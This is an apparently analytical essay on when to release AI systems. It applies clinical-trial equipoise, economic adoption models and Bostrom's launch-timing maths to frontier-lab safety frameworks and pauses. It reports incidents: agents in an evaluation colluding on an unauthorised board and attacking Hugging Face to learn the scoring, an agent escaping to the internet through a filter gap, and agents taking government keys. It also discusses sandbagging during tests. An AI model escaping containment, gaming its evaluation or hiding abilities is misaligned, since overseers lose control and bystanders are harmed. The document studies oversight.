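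If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the harm grows with the technology's power. The example discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, so the discounted total of a permanent harm that grows at 2.6 per cent a year is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, times the harm in the first year. At 3.8 per cent growth, the total is 500 times the first-year harm.

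These decades shouldn't guide decisions about a system that already saves lives. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, and at the slower rate it is only about 6 per cent better after ten years, so delaying early on gives up almost no benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the risk.

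The economist Joshua Gans built a reply on that assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, contrasts "lab learning", which needs no real users, with learning by doing, in which only use reveals the harm. Suppose a year of full use brings a benefit of 1 but does 4 units of damage if the technology is harmful. Someone who can't learn anything should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If a year of full use would reveal the harm, and people could then stop, adoption is worth trying for two years at any chance up to 40 per cent. (The January 2024 draft prints a formula that gives a higher limit, because of a sign error.)

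The table gives Gans's results on how the prospect of learning should change early adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | People can stop using it | People cannot stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may have reason to start |
| Laboratory work reveals harm | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists should not change |

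The top left cell is the most tempting for a developer and the easiest to misuse. The planner in Gans's model can stop using the technology after one period, but that period's damage will already have happened. If the damage comes from a single disaster, that may be most of it.

In the hospital example, the value of a limited release depends heavily on how likely it is to reveal the flaw. Suppose no laboratory test can find the flaw, so the hospitals use the system in a tenth of their wards for a year. If there is a flaw, it has a 60 per cent chance of appearing in that year, in which case it kills 1,000 people and the hospitals withdraw the system. This plan saves 476 lives on average, nearly as many as the laboratory test. But suppose, as Gans assumes, that the chance of discovery equals the share of wards using the system. A trial in a tenth of the wards then saves an average of 269 lives,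 fewer than immediate release everywhere. The best trial would cover just over half the wards and save an average of only 68 more lives than full release.

A small trial is most useful when it is much more likely to expose a flaw than its size would suggest. This may be true of common-cause failures, in which many copies of a system fail for the same reason, because testing a few copies may be enough to find the flaw. But if the failure occurs only when hospitals across the whole country overload a shared server, a trial in a tenth of the wards will miss it.

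### Who would choose to run the trial?

An unregulated developer will usually weigh the benefits and risks of release differently from a regulator, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that developers may sincerely think their products safer than regulators do. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but each additional user raises that likelihood by less. In one version, a trial a quarter of the size needed for certainty has a 50% chance of giving an answer.

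In that version, the best trial size grows with the square of the ratio between the expected value of the information and the cost of exposing one more user. A developer whose estimate of that ratio is twice the regulator's will run a trial four times as large as the regulator would choose. So an optimistic developer may well expose too many people even if it runs a trial.

Charging the developer for the harm, the usual economic remedy, fails here. If the charge comes after the harm, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too readily. If it comes before and depends on the developer's beliefs, the developer has a reason to misreport them. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage rule that doesn't require the regulator to know those beliefs. The regulator either allows full release or requires a limited trial, after which it approves or withdraws the product.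 They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial, though the company chose to run it voluntarily.

The result depends on judging what is best for society by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that overestimates the danger will order trials that aren't worth running, and the rule has no way to correct this error. The conclusion has also changed with the model. In a version from three years earlier, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that approval or compulsory testing was not enough, and recommended combining tests with liability for harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know what developers have privately learned, and recommends a more flexible limit, a quota on use that the regulator adjusts as it becomes more or less confident of safety.

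### Surgery for the whole species

The largest version of this problem concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure both disease and ageing.

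The simplest model in the paper compares launching at once with never launching. People now alive have about 40 more years on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

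People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now, m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's equations imply that people should wait until that risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Assume that the annual death rate is 1/40 before launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after it (m₁), and that safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. On these figures, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent. That takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent.

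The yearly risk of 1/40 is too high for short delays. It means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that death rate, the same formula gives a launch risk of about 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged during a long wait, but far fewer would die in the first few years than the basic model implies.

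In Bostrom's later models, valuing future years less usually favours waiting longer, and so does a reluctance to gamble with one's life. A better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner, as does giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor. An effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would make long delays much more attractive.

The most useful refinement is to distinguish between waiting before a system exists and waiting afterwards. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first months after the system is ready, because researchers can learn much more from it than from its predecessors. In many cases, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as Bostrom puts it. One version of this analysis adds safety tests that a system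 fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The launch date then depends on the results, moving earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. As in the hospital example, the tests help only if somebody is prepared to act on a bad result.

Bostrom says that none of this is a policy recommendation, and lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Better chips might also accumulate in the meantime and make progress more sudden once the pause ended.

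The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the patient has not agreed to the operation. He thinks most people would reject the bargain even at a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. A defender of Bostrom can reply that a healthy majority that votes to wait is also deciding for people who will die in the meantime. That is a fair point about who is harmed by delay, but it doesn't show that the dying may impose a lethal risk on everyone else. They have a stronger claim to treatments that they could accept for themselves.

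Averaging life expectancy also obscures whether some people gain at others' expense. Bostrom notes that the risk in the formula can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The average is therefore the same whether superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 90 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Few people would accept the second bargain. One can defend the first by arguing that taking a risk everyone shares is different from sacrificing some people for others, a distinction found in many moral theories. But that defence depends on something other than average life expectancy, so the average alone cannot show that the first bargain is acceptable.

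The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom does this deliberately, to see what follows if only existing people count, and leaves the other case for later work. The world would go on after most of the deaths that a delay would allow, whereas a failed launch could end its future as well. Someone who cares even moderately about later generations therefore has a reason to wait that these figures don't include. Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, argued that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

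## Can the test be applied to frontier models?

Companies regularly decide whether to train, test or release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The equipoise test fits these decisions less well than decisions about mammogram software or robotaxis, because those systems have a known job, known users and a known alternative.

### What a trial has and a frontier model lacks

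A trial starts from a stated use. Software that reads mammograms has one, but a single frontier model may plan a school's timetable, advise a patient and look for flaws in a bank's software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that under most AI risk standards, which date from before general-purpose models, developers are asked to begin with the system's intended use. The developer of a frontier model must also foresee misuse, and what the model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so no company can list in advance all the uses it would have to test.

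A frontier model has no fixed use, so a trial of it would have no defined population, single comparator or agreed endpoint. The model's medical advice might replace a doctor, a web search or nothing at all. Radiologists who disagree about software can agree to count the cancers it misses, but someone who values a model for its help with medical research and someone who fears its help with cyberattacks have no common outcome to count. Such an attack may also be too rare to appear in any trial.

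The harms of frontier models often fall on people who get none of the benefits. A patient in a drug trial takes on the drug's risks but may also benefit from it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients who are harmed may never have used the model. They are bystanders, like cyclists who share a road with robotaxis, so the support of a reasonable minority of experts is too weak a test for exposing them to the risk.

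### When the test itself goes wrong

Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility that advanced systems will hide dangerous abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose experts put the chance that a model would misbehave in real use at 10 per cent. If a test catches 90 per cent of such models, passing it lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If such models usually recognise the test and it catches only 10 per cent of them, passing lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. Repeating the test thousands of times adds nothing if the model recognises it every time.

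Even an honest model may have abilities that its testers failed to bring out. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement of what a model can do as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

Testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

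Testing mammogram software without letting anyone rely on its results protects patients, because the software can only read images. The same precaution did not protect Hugging Face, which did not rely on anything those agents produced and had never agreed to take part. A developer therefore needs good evidence that its containment works before it runs a dangerous test, much as drug companies do safety studies before they first give a new drug to volunteers.

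OpenAI accepted much of this in September. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. But the company calls that standard an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

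### Splitting a release into uses

A company can meet some of a trial's requirements by testing one use of a model at a time. The Kenyan trial used a language model only to comment on clinical officers' notes, which gave the researchers a clear comparator and endpoint without anyone having to judge whether the model was beneficial overall.

This works for the benefits of a particular use and for ordinary mistakes, but it needs some care and is slow. If a company tested 200 uses in which the model made no difference, and each trial had a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit, about five trials would find one. A new version of the model might also come out before most of the trials had finished.

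Splitting fails when the person who does the harm chooses the use. A company that releases a model for writing secure software has not excluded cyberattacks, because looking for a flaw to repair is almost the same task as looking for one to exploit. The company can enforce the boundary with filters and identity checks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR does not present as sufficient, would have developers verify the identity of anyone who gets access to a model's advanced hacking abilities. Experts then have to judge whether the filters and checks withstand people trying to get round them, which a trial with cooperative users can't test.

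Splitting the decision by use also does not help with harms that can happen before any release. A thief might steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The company's own staff might use the model to speed up work on a more dangerous successor. These risks come from the whole model, so a regulator would not reduce them by approving each public use separately.

### Holding back a model that can hack

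In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. These organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an example of a limited trial, but it could only partly resolve the main doubt, which was whether attackers would do more damage with such a model than defenders could prevent. The organisations could learn how many flaws the model found and how fast they could repair them, but not what criminals would do with it, because Anthropic had picked users it trusted.

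The evidence about the model's abilities was also mixed. A June review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Meanwhile, waiting disadvantaged everyone outside the selected group, including organisations that had to defend their software without the model and customers who wanted it for something unrelated to security.

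In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The doubt was now about the safeguards rather than the model. Caution also did less harm, mainly to people whose requests went to the weaker model, probably including some honest security researchers. Under the equipoise test, this is better than holding back the whole model while testing continues, because it withholds only the disputed uses. But it depends on evidence that the safeguards recognise dangerous requests, even when an attacker breaks a job into harmless-looking steps.

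OpenAI faced a similar decision over the summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level in the company's safety rules. More evaluation resolved that doubt two weeks later. *Path to Astra* concludes that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

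When a trial shows that a drug is dangerous, the company usually abandons it. OpenAI instead set out stronger safeguards for Astra's release. This is defensible, because the same ability that makes the model dangerous makes it useful to defenders. But it means that the evaluation established how dangerous Astra was without addressing whether to release it or whether the safeguards were good enough.

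### OpenAI's pause in September

A few weeks later, OpenAI made the decision that most resembles suspending a trial for safety. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI admitted its safety case had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming the repair and retesting the system with simulated attacks.

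OpenAI thus stated what it had believed, what had shown the belief to be wrong and what would justify a restart. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the restart date as 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development a few hours after another disclosure on 25 September.

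The conditions for restarting were clear but narrow. Repairing one filter does not show that agents can't find another way out. This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company said it expected to have to pause again. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, which removes a class of escape routes and is better evidence of safety than the repair alone.

OpenAI bore most of the direct burden of this pause, but its earlier decision to keep going also burdened other people. Condon reports that the company had to warn federal agencies about what its agents had done on government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education data service. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The agents do not seem to have obtained any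 private information in these cases, but the agencies had no say in whether to take the risk.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This resembles the phases of drug testing and rightly treats staff use as a kind of release. The review's value depends on whether the reviewers know beforehand which results would make them refuse approval.

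### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and that customers keep access to its current models.

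The passage names two goals and a month, but no result that Anthropic must achieve before it starts training. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have spent those weeks finishing other models anyway. A published test would have helped answer that question and let outsiders judge in January whether the wait had worked.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right if Anthropic loses weeks of its lead over its rivals while the rest of its research continues, so that the date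 when anyone builds a dangerous system hardly moves. For the same reason, the public probably loses very little by waiting. The delay is worth having if the security and alignment work succeeds, which matters much more than the extra days.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continues the practice as progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that longer waits also cause less delay than one might hope, because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

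### Are capability thresholds stopping rules?

Most frontier companies publish safety frameworks, which say in advance how they will respond to dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

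The best of these thresholds are much like a clinical trial's stopping rules, because anyone can check them and the developer tests against them on a schedule, as in a trial's interim analyses. In METR's example framework, a model reaches the danger level for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer runs at least a quick check whenever the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools.

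Most real frameworks are far vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. All scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests.

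A threshold can be precise but based on the wrong measure. xAI's framework accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If each attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A trial's stopping rule has a known error rate, but nobody knows how often a model below a capability threshold will help to cause a disaster.

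Crossing a threshold normally ends the comparison in a trial, whereas in a safety framework it usually means that the company adds safeguards and continues. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff had to halt development of a Critical model, but only until the company had specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. The company therefore writes both the rule for halting and the standard for resuming, and its chief executive, or the chief executive's appointee, makes the final decision.

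Companies can also change the rules after seeing the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began to revise its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. New rules may be stricter, and a company should use important new information. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power OpenAI needs, so the company was not merely looking for an easier standard. But people who have seen a trial's results for each treatment group should not redesign the trial. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A company that revises a threshold should at least publish what the old rule would have required for the model that prompted the change.

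California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. This gives developers some reason to honor the commitments in their frameworks, but also a reason to keep them vague.

Lifland doubts that thresholds can work at present, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over whether a model is safe enough. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power without knowing whether a model was hiding anything. But a cap would slow useful research as well as dangerous research, and it can't be used to decide when to release a model that already exists.

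Capability thresholds are also one-sided. The stopping rules of trials cover benefit as well as harm. Safety frameworks contain detailed criteria for when a model is too dangerous to release, but almost nothing about when the evidence is good enough that withholding the model would be wrong. A company can therefore satisfy its framework by never releasing a useful model.

### If a rival will release it anyway

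Many people in the industry want to slow down but say one company can't do so alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) similarly warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

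The strongest form of the argument concerns the comparator. If criminals can already get equally good help from a rival's model, they gain little from a second one, and withholding it deprives honest users while preventing almost no harm. This is a fair point about misuse, as long as the rival's model is as capable and as poorly guarded. It doesn't apply to harm that a company's own system does by itself, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which wouldn't have happened just because a rival had released a model.

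The argument also becomes dangerous when everyone uses it. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 10% of its current level. Each can truthfully say that its model made little difference, but together they multiply the chance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Comparing each model with the same fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI did so in one of its thresholds for biological weapons, which compared the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals could not make a new model look harmless. But Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to judge its security adequate if it matched the protection of other models with similar abilities.

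Even a company that trusts itself more than its rivals may have good reason to wait. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it develops the most advanced AI first and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. Dropping out would lower the chance of a good outcome, but a short delay might not. Suppose the company has a 50 per cent chance of being first, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70 per cent, and a delay would cut its chance of being first to 45 per cent. The delay is still worthwhile if the extra safety work raises the company's own chance of success from 80 to just over 82 per cent. If its competitors also wait, it needs even less improvement. The calculation depends heavily on how the company rates itself, and several companies can each believe that they are the most careful.

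*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) hopes that restraint will spread through a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices attract recruits and its competitors copy them to keep up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic also pulls its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that their copying its safety practices does not make up for this if those practices are still inadequate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down.

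A shared rule would remove much of the penalty for waiting. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants every developer to show that its safeguards work before it goes beyond agreed limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the first limit or what a company must do to pass. An American rule might not be enough. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and therefore probably an agreement with China. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

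A company that cites its rivals as a reason to release a model should say which harm those rivals would cause anyway, and how soon. If a competitor will match the model's hacking skill in six months, holding the model back can still give defenders six months to fix their software.

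## Who should judge that the evidence is strong enough?

Freedman could leave the judgment about equipoise to expert clinicians because medicine has a recognised community of them. They have similar training, they treat the kind of patients being studied, and most of them don't work for the company that makes the drug. AI has no such community, because the people who know a frontier model best usually work for its developer, and many of the people it could harm will never use it.

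### Which experts?

Radiologists are well placed to judge whether mammogram software reads images well. But the software may take over some of their work, which gives them a reason to judge it harshly. Staff at the company that makes it have a reason to be lenient if they own shares. Radiologists also aren't trained to assess whether one faulty update could reach every clinic at once. Software engineers and AI safety researchers know more about that. However, people who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so the balance of opinion in that field partly reflects who chose to enter it.

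Regulators answer to the public and can demand evidence, but they often rely on the same divided specialists to interpret it. The women who come for screening can't estimate how often the software will fail, but they have the best claim to decide how much its failures matter. If the software finds one more cancer but also leads to five needless biopsies, a radiologist can supply those numbers but has no special authority to say whether the women should accept the trade-off.

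It therefore makes more sense to find experts on each part of a decision than to look for one community that can judge it all. Radiologists can judge the readings, engineers can judge how far a fault might spread, and a public body that answers to the women being screened can weigh missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies. The developer's staff should give evidence on all three questions without deciding any of them.

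Freedman also required the experts to be informed of the results, and few people outside a frontier company are able to be. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an outsider who suspects that the low figure is right can't check properly.

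The informed experts on this question are Anthropic's researchers and a small team of outside reviewers, and the two groups don't entirely agree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Freedman had this kind of disagreement in mind, between people who have seen much of the same evidence. But the rest of the profession can't judge which group is being reasonable.

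### What the surveys show

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. The median estimate was 5 per cent among respondents asked about AI advances in general, and 10 per cent among a different group asked about the same outcome resulting from people's failure to control AI. The second probability can't really be higher than the first, because failure to control AI is only one way for AI to cause that outcome. The answers therefore seem to be rough impressions rather than measurements.

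The survey dates from late 2023, long before agents broke out of OpenAI's tests, but the range of opinion hasn't obviously narrowed since. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

Read literally, Freedman's definition counts this as equipoise, which could last for decades. But some of the disagreement may be uninformed. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who hear them, or that only worried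 people look for them, but in either case ignorance of the arguments isn't the kind of uncertainty that justifies a trial.

But better information may not end the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. After long discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. They then looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

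This fails Freedman's second condition, that a study should be able to settle the dispute. In the earlier example of the hospitals' dosing system, experts who put the chance of a fatal flaw between about 1.4 and 16 per cent should all have wanted the same one-year test. Estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent fall below and above that range, so people who disagree that much may not agree on whether to run another test.

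Equipoise is little help in judging whether AI will end in disaster this century. It can still help with smaller questions that bear on a release, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, or whether filters stop people from using it to do so. A sceptic and a pessimist can agree in advance on how to test either of these. They might still disagree afterwards about whether to release the model, so it matters a great deal who decides.

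### When the most optimistic company decides

At present, each company usually decides for itself. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the danger of this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air, and each must decide whether to publish. If just one of them publishes, the information gets out, even if most of the others think it a mistake.

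Suppose that ten companies could each release a similar model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each company estimates the net benefit honestly but with some random error, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard error below zero, each company has a 15.9 per cent chance of getting a positive estimate. The chance that at least one of them releases the model is

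1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ = 0.82.

The harm in this example comes from letting the highest of ten estimates determine whether the system is released, even though no company is reckless. The companies could avoid it by pooling their evidence or by agreeing to follow a majority. They could also each set a higher threshold. If each company waited until its own estimate was about 1.1 standard errors above zero, the chance of a release would fall back to about 16 per cent.

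Freedman similarly trusted a community over an individual because a doctor's hunch may be wrong in ways that colleagues would notice. But a doctor who wrongly prefers a treatment harms only their own patients, whereas a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights puts everyone at risk and can't take the weights back.

The unilateralist's curse is another reason why London's test, which requires support from only a reasonable minority of experts, is too weak for releasing a system that affects people who can't refuse it. Under that test, the most optimistic experts would in effect decide for the rest.

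Giving everyone a veto doesn't solve the problem, because the same arithmetic applies to blocking. *Who Can Say No?* presents the rocket launch as a model, where every station is asked in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. Suppose the true benefit of a release is one standard error above zero, and each of ten bodies can forbid it. The chance that at least one will wrongly do so is again 82 per cent. A wrongful veto matters less for a rocket, because engineers can look into the problem and launch the next day. A veto is easier to defend if it lapses unless somebody confirms it.

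If the ten instead released a model only when at least six estimates were positive, they would release the harmful one about 0.2 per cent of the time and block the good one about 1 per cent of the time. Real companies would do worse, because they rely on much of the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. They also all earn money from releases, and a vote wouldn't remove the bias this creates.

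### Outsiders at a desk inside

In a clinical trial, a disinterested data monitoring committee judges the evidence. The nearest equivalents in AI are new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement in some detail.

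In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that internal auditors report to the company's board. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead want an outside supervisor who can halt certain actions.

| | Trial monitoring committee | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Internal audit (proposed) | Outside supervisor (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
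| Access to data | All results by arm, from the start | Employee-like | A few models and selected evaluations, for six weeks | Unrestricted in principle | Employee-like |
| Independence | No continuing financial ties to the sponsor | Funded by donations | Unpaid, but OpenAI approves the staff | Employees or contractors who report to the board | Paid from a pooled fund |
| Right to publish | Advises the sponsor in private | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Reports to the board | Publishes any override |
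| Rules agreed beforehand | Charter with stopping guidelines | Anthropic's own thresholds | Scope and access, but no result that would delay a release | Audit plan approved by the board | Published list of actions it can halt |
| Power to stop | None, but regulators may act on its advice | None | None | None | Yes, for the listed actions |

The new arrangements improve on older practice most in the access they give outside testers. Testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes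 the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, though it may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Outside review of an AI system depends on the company's consent, whereas a drug company can't choose whether the regulator sees its results. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

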